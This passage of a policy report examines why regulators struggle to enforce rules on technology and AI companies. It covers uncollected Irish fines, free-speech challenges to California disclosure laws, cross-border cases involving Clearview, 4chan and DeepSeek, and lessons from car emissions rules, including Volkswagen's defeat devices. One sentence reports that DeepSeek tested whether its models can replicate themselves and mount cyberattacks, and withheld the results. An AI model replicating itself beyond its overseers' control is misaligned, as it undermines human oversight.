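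The AI Office would run a similar risk if it fined a company for inadequate safeguards, because that decision would rest on contestable technical analysis, as the Intel one did.

### Ireland's uncollected fines

Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the main EU privacy regulator for many large technology companies, including Google, Meta and TikTok. It has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines but collected barely €20 million, less than half of 1%, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026).

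The gap is largely due to Irish procedure. The regulator's fines become payable only after a court confirms them. A company has 28 days to appeal, and if it does, it pays nothing while the case continues, without having to persuade a judge to suspend the fine. If it doesn't appeal, the regulator still has to ask a court to confirm the fine, but this is normally a formality.

A single appeal can hold up a great deal of money, and litigation can also delay an order to change conduct. In 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission completed four large inquiries and imposed fines of more than €530.77 million, according to Telecompaper's *DPC publishes annual report*. Almost all of that was one €530 million fine on TikTok for sending Europeans' data to China. The commission had also ordered TikTok to stop the transfers, but in June 2026 it was reconsidering the ban after a court ruling, according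 to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026).

Some of these cases were slow even before the companies appealed. In September 2026 the regulator fined Google €403 million over its use of location data, following complaints dating from 2018 (The Irish Times' *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs*, 2026). By 9 November Google had challenged the decision, which contained eight findings of infringement (The Irish Times' *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data*, 2026). Companies can also argue about which court should hear their challenges. After the regulator fined WhatsApp €225 million in 2021, the company sued in both the Irish and the EU courts. The EU case reached the Court of Justice on the preliminary question of whether WhatsApp could bring it.

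The companies may still have to pay the other 99%. More than a quarter of the total is the regulator's €1.2 billion fine against Meta in 2023, and the Irish courts may eventually confirm much of the rest. Google had also made several changes to how it handles user data before the regulator fined it. Still, a manager deciding today whether to break a rule would be right to expect many years to pass before the company pays a fine.

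### Are regulators simply too small?

Ireland's regulator had a budget of about €28 million in 2024. Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in that much revenue roughly every 45 minutes, and it took in the equivalent of the FTC's annual budget of about $426 million in less than half a day. These comparisons exaggerate the imbalance in any one case, because Alphabet spends only a small part of its revenue on lawyers and a regulator can concentrate on a few targets.

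Legal staff would be a better measure, but companies rarely publish the numbers. Microsoft has said its legal and corporate affairs department has about 2,000 people, many of whom are not litigators. The whole FTC had about 1,300 employees in 2024, covering everything from mergers to telephone scams. The AI Office's safety unit has just over 40 people.

More staff would help a regulator most before it issues a decision, while it controls the pace. Extra staff would do little about Ireland's €4.5 billion in uncollected fines, because the regulator there, though small, has already imposed them and is now waiting for the courts to rule.

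Governments can fund a regulator by charging the companies it supervises. The EU does this under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, but Meta and TikTok sued over how the Commission calculated the fee. In September 2025 the General Court ruled that the Commission had set out its method in the wrong kind of legal act and gave it up to a year to fix this.

### Can a company refuse to publish on free speech grounds?

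Besides lobbying Congress to displace a state law, a company can ask a court to strike it down. The First Amendment limits a government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and it protects companies too. A law that makes a developer publish a safety framework compels speech. Whether it survives depends largely on which of three tests a court applies, as Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*:

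- Strict scrutiny is the default when the government dictates what someone must say. The law has to serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to it. Few laws pass.
- Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech, such as advertising. The law has to advance a substantial interest directly and demand no more than necessary.
- *Zauderer* review, which takes its name from a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements, covers "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial disclosures. They need only be reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Most pass.

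#### X Corp. v. Bonta

California's AB 587 required large social media companies to post their terms of service and report to the attorney general twice a year. The reports had to say whether and how each company defined hate speech or racism, extremism, disinformation, harassment, foreign political interference and drug distribution. They also had to include statistics on the posts it had flagged in these categories. Companies faced penalties of up to $15,000 per violation per day. X Corp., which owns X, formerly Twitter, sued in September 2023.

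A district court refused to block the law, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, reversed that decision on 4 September 2024 (Smith, 2024, *X Corp. v. Bonta*). It held that the category reports were probably not commercial speech because they were not advertisements, X had no economic motive to write them, and they would reveal the company's opinions on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics". California argued that it was only asking for transparency. The court answered that it matters what a company has to disclose, because otherwise a state could make a company disclose its managers' political affiliations on the grounds that some customers might care.

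The court therefore applied strict scrutiny, and California did not argue that the reports could survive it. The judges thought the state could have informed consumers by requiring less, for example by asking whether a company moderated certain categories of content without making it define them. The court did not decide whether the state could require companies to report their terms of service and describe how they enforce them. In February 2025 California agreed not to enforce the category reports and to pay about $345,000 of X's legal costs.

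#### Would SB 53 survive?

A safety framework differs from those reports in ways that help California. It describes a company's own product and procedures rather than its views on what other people say. The risk of a model helping to build a biological weapon is also probably less politically divisive than the meaning of "hate speech". Many AI companies published frameworks before any law required it, partly to reassure customers, so a court might see an economic motive. The Ninth Circuit accepted that a platform's existing policies may be commercial speech.

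But SB 53 does more than make companies publish existing documents. The state chooses the topics, and developers must explain how they set thresholds for catastrophe, which experts disagree about. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe another case, in which the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law on children's online safety. The law required companies to report the risks their products posed to children and how they would reduce them, which sounds much like a safety framework.

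A ruling on climate disclosure makes SB 53 look more vulnerable in one respect and safer in another. On 9 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit let California require large companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy, according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026). The court treated those figures as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. But it held that a second law, SB 261, which requires companies to report their financial risks from climate change, was probably unconstitutional because it would force them to make predictions and value judgements on a politically contested subject.

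By analogy, California could probably require a developer to disclose which tests it ran and the results. The summaries of catastrophic risk assessments that SB 53 requires look more like SB 261's reports, because assessing whether a model might contribute to mass deaths means making a prediction. The state could reply that the future of AI models is a less partisan subject than climate change and that the predictions concern the company's own product. No company appears to have challenged SB 53 on this ground yet.

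In the climate ruling, the court also suggested that California could have reduced emissions by regulating them directly, which it considered less restrictive of speech. By that reasoning, a law requiring developers to run a particular safety test could be easier to defend than one requiring them to write publicly about the danger. This is awkward for legislators who chose disclosure because it seemed the lighter form of regulation. SB 53's duty to follow a framework also regulates conduct, so it might survive if a court struck down only the duty to publish, though outsiders would then find it much harder to notice a breach.

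A company may benefit from a court case without winning it. In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit suspended SB 261, California's climate disclosure law, while the appeal continued. Thousands of companies would otherwise have had to publish their first reports by 1 January 2026, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261 Implementation Halted* (2025).

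#### xAI's challenge to the training data law

The first AI case to raise these questions on appeal concerns AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of the data used to train their systems. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources of the data and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued as the law took effect at the start of 2026.

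xAI argues that the law unconstitutionally compels speech, is too vague, and would take its trade secrets without compensation. It says even a partial list of sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replies that the required summaries are factual and help people compare products, and that xAI has not identified any particular secret it would have to reveal (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

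On 4 March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. He reasoned that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they give people information they need to choose between xAI's model and others (quoted in the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). But he declined to use the lenient *Zauderer* test, because the Supreme Court has applied it only to misleading advertising. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that he also saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win.

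The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Popular AI reported that the court had not published a decision by 28 November. The law remained in force in the meantime.

Legal experts worry that a broad ruling for xAI could undermine other transparency laws, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. SB 53 already lets developers redact trade secrets, so a ruling based only on secrecy would do it little damage. A ruling that information about how a company builds its product is not commercial speech would do far more, because most of a safety framework is such information. Sokhansanj and Arnold think transparency laws can survive if legislators ask for facts closely tied to the product instead of judgements.

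### How regulators can respond

A regulator can respond to a slow case most directly with an interim order, which applies while the case continues. In June 2019 the European Commission began investigating Broadcom, an American chipmaker, over contracts that pushed customers to buy only from it. Less than four months later, the Commission issued an interim order telling Broadcom to stop applying the disputed terms. Broadcom offered lasting changes the following year, and the Commission accepted them. A Californian court could similarly order OpenAI to isolate its riskiest experiments before deciding whether the company broke the law. But a regulator needs convincing evidence to justify an interim order, and it usually has the least evidence early in a case.

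If a company destroys or withholds evidence, a court may allow an adverse inference, which is an assumption that the missing material would have hurt the company. Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, benefited from this when it sued Google over the Google Play app store. Google had let employees' chats delete automatically after 24 hours, despite its duty to preserve evidence. The judge told jurors they could infer that the lost messages were unfavourable to Google, and in December 2023 they found for Epic. Adverse inferences make obstruction riskier, because a company can lose on a point that the missing documents might not have proved.

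States can also form a coalition to divide up the documents and hire experts together, and the company can't end the case by settling with its weakest opponent. Meta faced 51 attorneys general at once before it settled. But coalitions have to agree on a strategy, and a few members may want to settle early.

Legislators can help reduce delay by setting deadlines and writing rules whose violation is easier to prove. Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, which applies to the largest online platforms, the Commission must try to finish a case within twelve months. The act also bans platforms from ranking their own services more favourably than rivals', so the Commission no longer has to show that the practice harmed competition, as it had to in Google Shopping. The Commission opened cases against Apple and Meta under other parts of the act in March 2024 and fined them €500 million and €200 million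 thirteen months later, and both companies appealed.

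## What can a government do when the company is based abroad?

A government can usually write rules that cover a foreign company, because the company has customers in the country. Making the company obey is much harder if its staff, servers and money are all elsewhere. European regulators have fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, roughly €100 million, and there is no sign that Clearview has paid any of it. Rules are easier to enforce against the leading American AI developers because they have offices and paying customers in Europe, but the US government may retaliate on their behalf.

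### Two kinds of jurisdiction

Lawyers distinguish the power to make a rule (prescriptive jurisdiction) from the power to carry it out (enforcement jurisdiction). A country's rules can apply well beyond its borders. The EU's AI Act and its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), can both cover companies with no European office. The GDPR applies if such a company offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there.

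A government can mostly enforce its laws only within its own territory. In a 1927 case about a collision between a French and a Turkish ship, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. A French regulator can send a letter to a company in New York, but it can't send officers to seize a computer there. If the company ignores the letter and keeps its money in America, the regulator needs help from an American court.

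Courts often enforce damages that a private person has won abroad, but they rarely help a foreign government collect a fine. US Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in 1825 that "the courts of no country execute the penal laws of another". Most American states have a statute on recognising foreign money judgments that excludes fines and penalties, and English courts follow a similar rule. A fine carries out a government's policy, so a judge who collected one for a foreign state would be applying that state's policy at home. Judges who chose which foreign fines to enforce would also be passing judgment on other governments.

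### Clearview AI

Clearview uses automated programs to collect images of faces from the public internet, as the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025) describes, and sells searches of the resulting database, mainly to police forces. It asked none of the people in the pictures. Five European data protection authorities have fined it:

| Authority | Announced | Penalty |
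|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million |
| France | May 2023 | €5.2 million for ignoring the earlier order |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million, and up to €5.1 million more for continued violations |

The authorities also ordered Clearview to stop collecting images of their residents' faces or to delete the ones it had. Clearview answered that it had no office or customers in the EU, and its chief legal officer called the Dutch decision "unenforceable", a description that has so far been accurate. The British regulator put the database at more than 20 billion images in 2022, and the Dutch regulator put it at more than 30 billion in 2024.

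Clearview challenged the British fine, and the First-tier Tribunal ruled in its favour in October 2023. According to 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment*, the tribunal thought Clearview's activities fell within the territorial reach of the GDPR but outside its subject matter, because its clients were foreign police and security agencies, whose work the law doesn't regulate. According to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the Upper Tribunal disagreed in October 2025 and restored the regulator's jurisdiction, then let Clearview appeal in December.

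The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. The judges must decide whether Clearview itself monitors people's behaviour, whether its work at least relates to monitoring by its clients, and whether serving foreign states takes that work outside the law (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). Clearview also argues that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). No ruling had been reported by early December.

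More than four years after the fine, Clearview and the regulator are still arguing about whether the rule covers the company. If the regulator wins, it will have established only that the rule applies to Clearview (prescriptive jurisdiction), and it will still have to find Clearview assets to seize.

Some Europeans have targeted the people who run the company. In 2024 the Dutch authority said it was looking into whether Clearview's directors could be personally liable, on the theory that they knew of the violations and could have stopped them. In October 2025 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers. No prosecution is publicly known. Unlike a fine on the company, a conviction could make it risky for the managers to travel to Europe, though it would not by itself bring them to Austria.

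Europe has had difficulty with Clearview mainly because the company is based in the United States, where American courts have power over it. In 2022, Clearview settled a lawsuit in Illinois by agreeing not to sell its database to most private companies anywhere in the United States. In 2025, a federal judge in Chicago approved another settlement that gives the people in the database a 23% stake in the company, because it didn't have the cash to pay them.

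### Ofcom and 4chan

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, enforces the Online Safety Act, which requires websites with British users to assess the risk of illegal content and keep children away from pornography. According to court extracts in Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026), the anonymous American message board 4chan claimed more than 20 million monthly visitors and used its British share, over 7%, to attract advertisers. That is about 1.4 million British visitors, so Ofcom had a reasonable case that its rules applied.

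On 14 April 2025 Ofcom asked 4chan for its risk assessment. It got no answer, and in October it fined 4chan £20,000, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days. In March 2026 it fined 4chan another £520,000, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025). Of that, £450,000 was for failing to check users' ages. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels* reports that when Ofcom demanded the money again, 4chan's lawyer, Preston Byrne, replied with an AI-generated picture of a hamster.

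4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, had also sued Ofcom in Washington in August 2025, arguing that its demands violated their constitutional rights. They lost on 15 September 2026, when Judge Rudolph Contreras held that Ofcom is part of a foreign state and so is immune from such suits. He wrote that the forums were using American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield", according to Curcio (2026), in *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight*.

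The ruling did little to help Ofcom in practice. Neither forum has staff or equipment outside the United States, so Ofcom would probably have to collect its fines through an American court. The judge observed that such courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, and needn't enforce foreign penalties even if they are constitutional. These remarks don't bind other judges, but Byrne (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, understandably treats them as a victory. Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told MPs in October that if foreign courts got in the way, at some point "we won't be able to recover that money".

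4chan is an extreme case, but Ofcom has the same difficulty with many small sites. By 6 October it had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth more than £7 million in total. Griffiths (2026), the head of Ofcom's online safety group, told a House of Lords committee that only two providers had paid, contributing £135,000 between them, less than 2% of the total. Griffiths added that some services deliberately incorporate in countries that reveal little about a company's owners.

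These cases at least require few staff. The 4chan investigation occupied between about one and three full-time staff in a typical month, according to Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026). But the same document shows that Ofcom had no strategy paper on collecting penalties from foreign companies without British assets. This seems a strange omission, since Ofcom had begun by targeting such companies.

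### Italy and DeepSeek

A regulator that can't collect a fine from a foreign company may still be able to keep the company out of its country's market. On 28 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the Chinese AI company DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected and where it stored them. The next day the app was missing from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, according to Reuters' *Italy's privacy watchdog blocks Chinese AI app DeepSeek* (2025). DeepSeek told the Garante that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante (2025) called this reply "entirely unsatisfactory" and on 30 January ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data.

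The order blocked less than the headlines implied. DeepSeek said it had removed the app itself, according to Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*, so the most visible restriction came from the company, before the order. People who had already installed the app reported that it still worked, and they could still reach the web version, according to Madhyamam's *Italy's watchdog blocks Chinese AI DeepSeek*. Romano's legal commentary reports that unspecified "malicious attacks" made the website unavailable for a time, but registered users could still get in. Global Trade Alert's *Data Protection Authority blocks DeepSeek AI from app stores in Italy* (2025) lists the measure as still in force.

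DeepSeek did not accept the Garante's authority in that exchange, but it has since been more cooperative with Italy's competition authority. In June 2025 that authority began investigating whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its chatbot can invent facts. The authority closed the case around the end of the year, after DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve the warnings.

South Korea had more success with DeepSeek over privacy than Italy did. In February 2025 DeepSeek appointed a local agent, admitted that it had neglected Korean law and suspended new downloads of its app. The regulator found that DeepSeek had been sending users' prompts to a company linked to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. DeepSeek stopped, revised its privacy policy and let users keep their prompts out of training. Downloads resumed in late April. Korea may have succeeded because it offered DeepSeek a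 clear way back into the market, though DeepSeek may also have cared more about Korean users than Italian ones.

#### Why published weights weaken a ban

DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model ten days before the Italian order. Anyone with suitable computers could download and run the model without using DeepSeek's app or servers, and by the end of January Microsoft and Amazon were offering it to their cloud customers. An Italian company could therefore legally use the model behind the banned chatbot.

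This hardly mattered to the Garante, which was worried about Italians' data going to China, because a copy running in Milan sends no data there. It would matter a great deal if the model itself were dangerous. If the AI Office found that a foreign model with published weights could help someone make a biological weapon, it could ask the provider to withdraw the model. The provider could delete its own copy, and platforms such as Hugging Face could remove theirs, but nobody could recall the copies already on private machines.

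Publishing a model also weakens regulators' bargaining position, because a developer that gives its model away may earn little in Europe and so lose little by leaving. To prevent harm, regulators have to influence the developer before it publishes, when they may not know what the model can do. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can replicate themselves and mount cyberattacks, but Zhang and colleagues note that it did not disclose the results.

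This is the main reason a European regulator would find it hard to act against the Chinese signatories that never published the frameworks they promised at Seoul. Their own government can act against them much more easily.

### Local representatives

Legislators have tried to make foreign companies easier to reach by requiring them to appoint a local representative. Under Article 54 of the AI Act, a provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it puts a general-purpose model on the market there. The exemption for open-source models without systemic risk also applies to this requirement.

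The representative must check that the provider has drawn up the required technical documents, keep a copy for ten years, give the AI Office the information it asks for and cooperate with its inquiries. If the representative believes the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. A representative that takes this duty seriously could be a useful source of warnings, since its resignation would give the office a reason to question the provider.

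But the representative may be a small firm that represents dozens of clients. It can't retrain a model or open the provider's servers, and it knows only what the provider tells it. It also doesn't have to pay the provider's fines, because Article 101 imposes them on providers. The EU's Digital Services Act is stricter and lets authorities hold a platform's legal representative liable for the platform's failures. That gives a regulator somebody local to pursue, but it also makes the job harder to fill, and a representative with few assets could not pay a large fine.

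South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, imposes a similar duty on large foreign companies with no Korean office. A company must appoint a domestic agent if it has annual revenue above 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million), sells more than 10 billion won of AI services, or averages at least a million daily users in Korea. The agent's tasks include reporting to the science ministry on the safety measures for the most powerful models. If the agent fails in these duties, the law treats the failure as the company's own.

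The maximum fine for not appointing an agent is 30 million won, or about $20,000. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that much every 13 seconds. The Korean government has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, which ends in late January 2027. For now, a company's main reason to comply is to stay on good terms with the ministry.

Another weakness is that the duty to appoint a local representative must itself be enforced against a company abroad. Italy's 2022 decision ordered Clearview to appoint a representative in the EU, and Clearview could ignore that order as easily as it ignored the fine. A local representative makes it easier to deal with a company that already intends to stay in the market.

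### Retaliation by the company's home government

Even when a regulator can collect a fine from a foreign company, its government may face political backlash from the company's home country. On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first penalty under the Digital Services Act. The Commission said X's blue check marks misled users about which accounts were verified, its archive of advertisements was inadequate, and it obstructed researchers' access to public data. None of these charges was about failing to remove posts, but senior American officials, including Secretary of State Marco Rubio, described the fine as an attack on American companies and free speech.

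On 16 December the US Trade Representative threatened to impose fees or restrictions on European service companies and named several possible targets, including SAP, Spotify and Mistral. A week later the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States. One was Thierry Breton, the former commissioner most closely associated with the Digital Services Act, and the other four worked for groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation.

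American companies are also under pressure from their own government not to comply. The Record reports that in August 2025 they heard the FTC might act against them for following European and British content rules. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) describes two bills in Congress, the GRANITE and HOMEFRONT Acts, that would remove foreign regulators' immunity so that Americans could sue them in American courts. 4chan's suit might have survived under such a law. Both bills will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them before then.

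The threats did not stop European enforcement in 2026. In January the Commission opened a new investigation of X over sexualised images made by its chatbot, Grok. In February X asked the EU's General Court to annul the €120 million fine. In July the Commission fined the Chinese marketplace AliExpress €550 million for failing to keep counterfeit and unsafe goods off its platform, according to IBTimes UK's *AliExpress Hit With €550 Million EU Fine Over Illegal Goods* (2026). In the autumn the Commission sent its formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic.

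It is harder to know what the Commission would have done without the threats. AliExpress's fine was more than four times X's, but the companies' violations and businesses differed, so the comparison doesn't prove that Europe treats American firms gently. There is some evidence that trade affects timing. In September 2025 the EU's trade commissioner reportedly held up a €2.95 billion competition fine on Google for several days because of negotiations with Washington. Such pressure might also lead a regulator to choose a smaller fine or not open a case, without outsiders knowing.

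A fine on OpenAI for unsafe testing might be politically easier to impose than the €120 million fine on X, because it would have nothing to do with speech and California is suing over the same events. But 3% of a large developer's turnover could be many times that amount, and the US government regards its AI companies as strategically important.

### Which levers work best?

These cases suggest that a company's local assets are a government's most reliable source of leverage, followed by market access, pressure on app stores and cloud providers, procurement and, for now, cooperation between regulators.

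If a company has property in Britain, Griffiths explains, Ofcom can get a court judgment for the unpaid fine and send bailiffs. Companies in that position behave differently from 4chan. When Ofcom demanded figures on how many users saw harmful content, Meta, TikTok and X challenged the demand in the High Court in London and lost in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026). Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, told MPs that month that the regulator had two lawyers in court against the three companies' 50, but also that X "has changed" and Meta was engaging with Ofcom despite having sued it three times (the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of Ofcom* (2026)). Local assets don't make a company pay quickly, as Ireland's uncollected fines show, but they keep it dealing with the regulator and the courts.

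Restricting market access can work even when a company has no local assets, provided the company wants the market. This approach was more effective against DeepSeek in Korea than in Italy. A company can also leave. According to Tsai, four of the sites Ofcom fined blocked British users instead of paying, and three carried on unchanged. Blocking partly succeeds because it protects most local users, but the fine remains unpaid. Ofcom can't ask a court to disrupt a company's business over an unpaid fine alone, though Griffiths has suggested that Parliament change this. Leaving the EU would be very expensive for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so the AI Office has much more bargaining power over them than Ofcom has over a message board.

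App stores, payment companies and internet providers usually have local assets even when the offending company doesn't. Ofcom can ask a court to order them to withdraw their services from the company or block its site. When the EU's ban on AI "nudification" apps took effect in December 2026, the Commission was already questioning Google, Apple and Meta about how such apps reach users (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). Some users still get through, as with the DeepSeek app, and anyone with a virtual private network can get round a national block. A cloud provider could do far more damage to a company's business by refusing to run its models, but none of these cases tested that.

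A government can refuse to buy a foreign company's product, and its regulators can penalise domestic public bodies for using it. In 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police for using Clearview, and the Dutch authority later warned Dutch organisations not to use it. Clearview says it now has no customers in the EU, but that did not stop it from collecting images of Europeans' faces, because its revenue comes from elsewhere. A government could quickly decide not to buy an AI model, but this might make little difference to a developer with customers all over the world.

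Cooperation ranks last because it depends on the company's home government. Five European authorities reached similar conclusions about Clearview, but agreeing did not help them collect any money, because none of them had power over the company. Katten's *Dear Ofcom your case is legally void* reports 4chan's complaint that Ofcom had emailed its notices instead of using the treaty on legal assistance between Britain and the United States. But a request under that treaty would have required American officials to help enforce a law their government opposes. With a willing partner, cooperation could be the most effective option, as the Illinois settlements suggest. The European Commission might find such a partner in California, whose attorney general could use OpenAI's answers to the AI Office if the AI Act's confidentiality rules allow the Commission to share them.

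## What happened in other industries when voluntary promises became law?

European carmakers missed a voluntary target for carbon dioxide emissions and later met a binding one, although much of the improvement appeared only in laboratory tests. American chemical companies ran a voluntary programme whose members cut pollution no faster than other firms. Online platforms dropped almost a third of their promises about disinformation just before the EU gave those promises more legal weight. Oil prices and politics changed over the same years, and there were recessions, so the effect of the law is hard to isolate in any of these cases.

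### Carmakers and carbon dioxide

In March 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA) promised to cut the average emissions of its members' new cars to 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008. That was 25% below the 1995 level of 186 g/km, according to DieselNet's *EU*, a guide to the agreements. Japanese and Korean carmakers promised to reach the same level by 2009. Together the three groups sold about 90% of the cars in the EU.

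This pledge had a numerical target, a deadline and an official test, which made it far more precise than most AI safety commitments. But the members of each association had to reach the target collectively, so no carmaker could break the promise on its own. Missing the target carried no penalty, only the prospect that the EU would legislate.

Emissions fell steeply in the late 1990s, as many buyers switched to diesel, and then barely fell for several years. Just Auto quoted an EU source who expected European carmakers to reach 145 to 148 g/km in 2008, but the average for all new cars that year was about 154. The campaign group Transport & Environment argued in *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009) that the failure of the voluntary commitment was clear by 2006 and inspired the binding targets that followed.

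Regulation 443/2009, adopted in April 2009, limited the average CO2 emissions of new cars to 130 g/km (European Parliament, *Emission performance standards for new passenger cars*, 2009). The limit covered 65% of each manufacturer's new cars in 2012 and all of them from 2015, with a limit of 95 g/km from 2020 (IEA, *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009 on emission performance standards for new passenger cars*). Each manufacturer now had its own target, adjusted for the weight of its cars. The European Commission (2009) saw no need to keep monitoring progress towards the earlier voluntary pledge.

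A carmaker that missed its target owed €5 per car for the first gram over, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each gram after that. From 2019 it owed €95 for every gram. A company that sold a million cars and missed by five grams would have paid €235 million before 2019 and €475 million from 2019. The Commission could calculate the penalty from registration data, without proving negligence or estimating the damage.

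| Year | Official average for new cars (g/km) | State of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 186 | Baseline for the voluntary target |
| 2001 | 170 | Voluntary target |
| 2007 | 159 | Commission proposes binding limits |
| 2008 | 154 | Deadline for ACEA's target of 140 |
| 2015 | 120 | Limit of 130 covers all new cars |
| 2019 | 122 | Last year before the stricter limit |
| 2020 | 108 | Limit of 95 begins to apply |

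(The 2020 average could exceed 95 because the rules left out each manufacturer's dirtiest 5% of cars that year and counted electric cars twice.)

The official average for new-car CO2 emissions in Europe fell by less than 2 grams per kilometre a year between 2001 and 2007, and by almost 5 between 2008 and 2015. The law was not the only cause. Transport & Environment noted that in 2008 carmakers were also reacting to record oil prices and new emissions-based car taxes, before recession cut sales. Its director argued that the law was already having an effect. According to Zemo Partnership's *European new car CO2 emissions fell 3.3% in 2008*, the companies furthest from their targets generally made the largest cuts in 2008. This fits the director's argument, though those companies may also have had the easiest cuts left to make.

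The later years are better evidence. Carmakers had met the 130 g/km limit early, and from 2016 to 2019, with no tighter limit yet in force, average emissions rose every year. They then fell by about 12% in 2020, when the new limit took effect and sales of electric cars rose sharply. Several governments were subsidising electric cars, and buyers had been abandoning diesel, but the timing is hard to explain without the deadline. Volkswagen missed its 2020 target by about 0.5 g/km and expected to pay more than €100 million.

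Companies can also negotiate changes to binding limits. In 2025 the EU let carmakers that were behind on that year's limit average their emissions over three years. But the industry first had to persuade the Commission, the Parliament and the member states.

#### The gap between laboratory and road

All these figures come from laboratory tests. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, compared them with the fuel drivers actually used. It found that cars emitted about 8% more on the road than in the laboratory in 2001, and about 42% more in 2015. Applying those percentages to the official averages gives an estimated fall in real emissions of only about 7% between 2001 and 2015, compared with the official fall of 30%.

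Much of this was legal. The old test let carmakers use a carefully prepared car and run it at the warm end of the permitted temperature range, where engines use less fuel. The economist Mathias Reynaert studied car sales in seven European countries and attributed the fall in official emissions around the time of the regulation to new technology and gaming of the test. Carmakers had not shifted their sales towards smaller cars or made cleaner ones relatively cheaper.

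The EU introduced a more realistic test in 2017 and later required fuel meters in new cars. The first data from those meters, published in 2024, showed that petrol and diesel cars emitted about 20% more than their official figures. Plug-in hybrids emitted about three and a half times their official figures, mainly because their owners charged them less often than the test assumed.

The regulation worked, but considerably less well than its own statistics suggest. Regulators learned this only because someone could measure fuel use independently of the test.

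#### Volkswagen

Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests for nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs, and this was plainly illegal. The company programmed about 11 million diesel cars to turn their pollution controls fully on when they detected an official test, and to turn them down in normal driving. Some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit on the road.

Outside researchers found Volkswagen's excess emissions before regulators did. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT) hired researchers at West Virginia University, who put portable equipment in a few diesel cars, drove them around California and published the results in 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and offered a recall. California's Air Resources Board tested the repaired cars, found that they still polluted too much, and together with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) threatened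 not to approve the company's 2016 diesel models. Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had cheated on emissions tests.

The diesel emissions scandal had cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion by 2020. In the United States, the company pleaded guilty to criminal charges, paid $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, and agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to buy back cars, compensate owners and reduce pollution. German prosecutors fined it €1 billion in 2018, and courts in both countries sent some employees to prison.

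Europe had banned defeat devices too, and by 2011 the Commission's own scientists had measured high emissions from diesel cars on the road. But national authorities approved the cars, and an approval from one country was valid in all the others. Germany's authority therefore had to police one of Germany's largest employers, and the Commission could not fine a carmaker if a national authority did nothing. The American agencies had their own laboratories, no comparable stake in the company and the power to keep next year's models off the market. The EU has since copied some of this, and since September 2020 the Commission has been able to test cars itself and fine carmakers up to €30,000 per vehicle.

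### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

The American chemical industry launched its Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Every member of the Chemical Manufacturers Association had to adopt the programme, which consisted of ten principles and more than 100 management practices.

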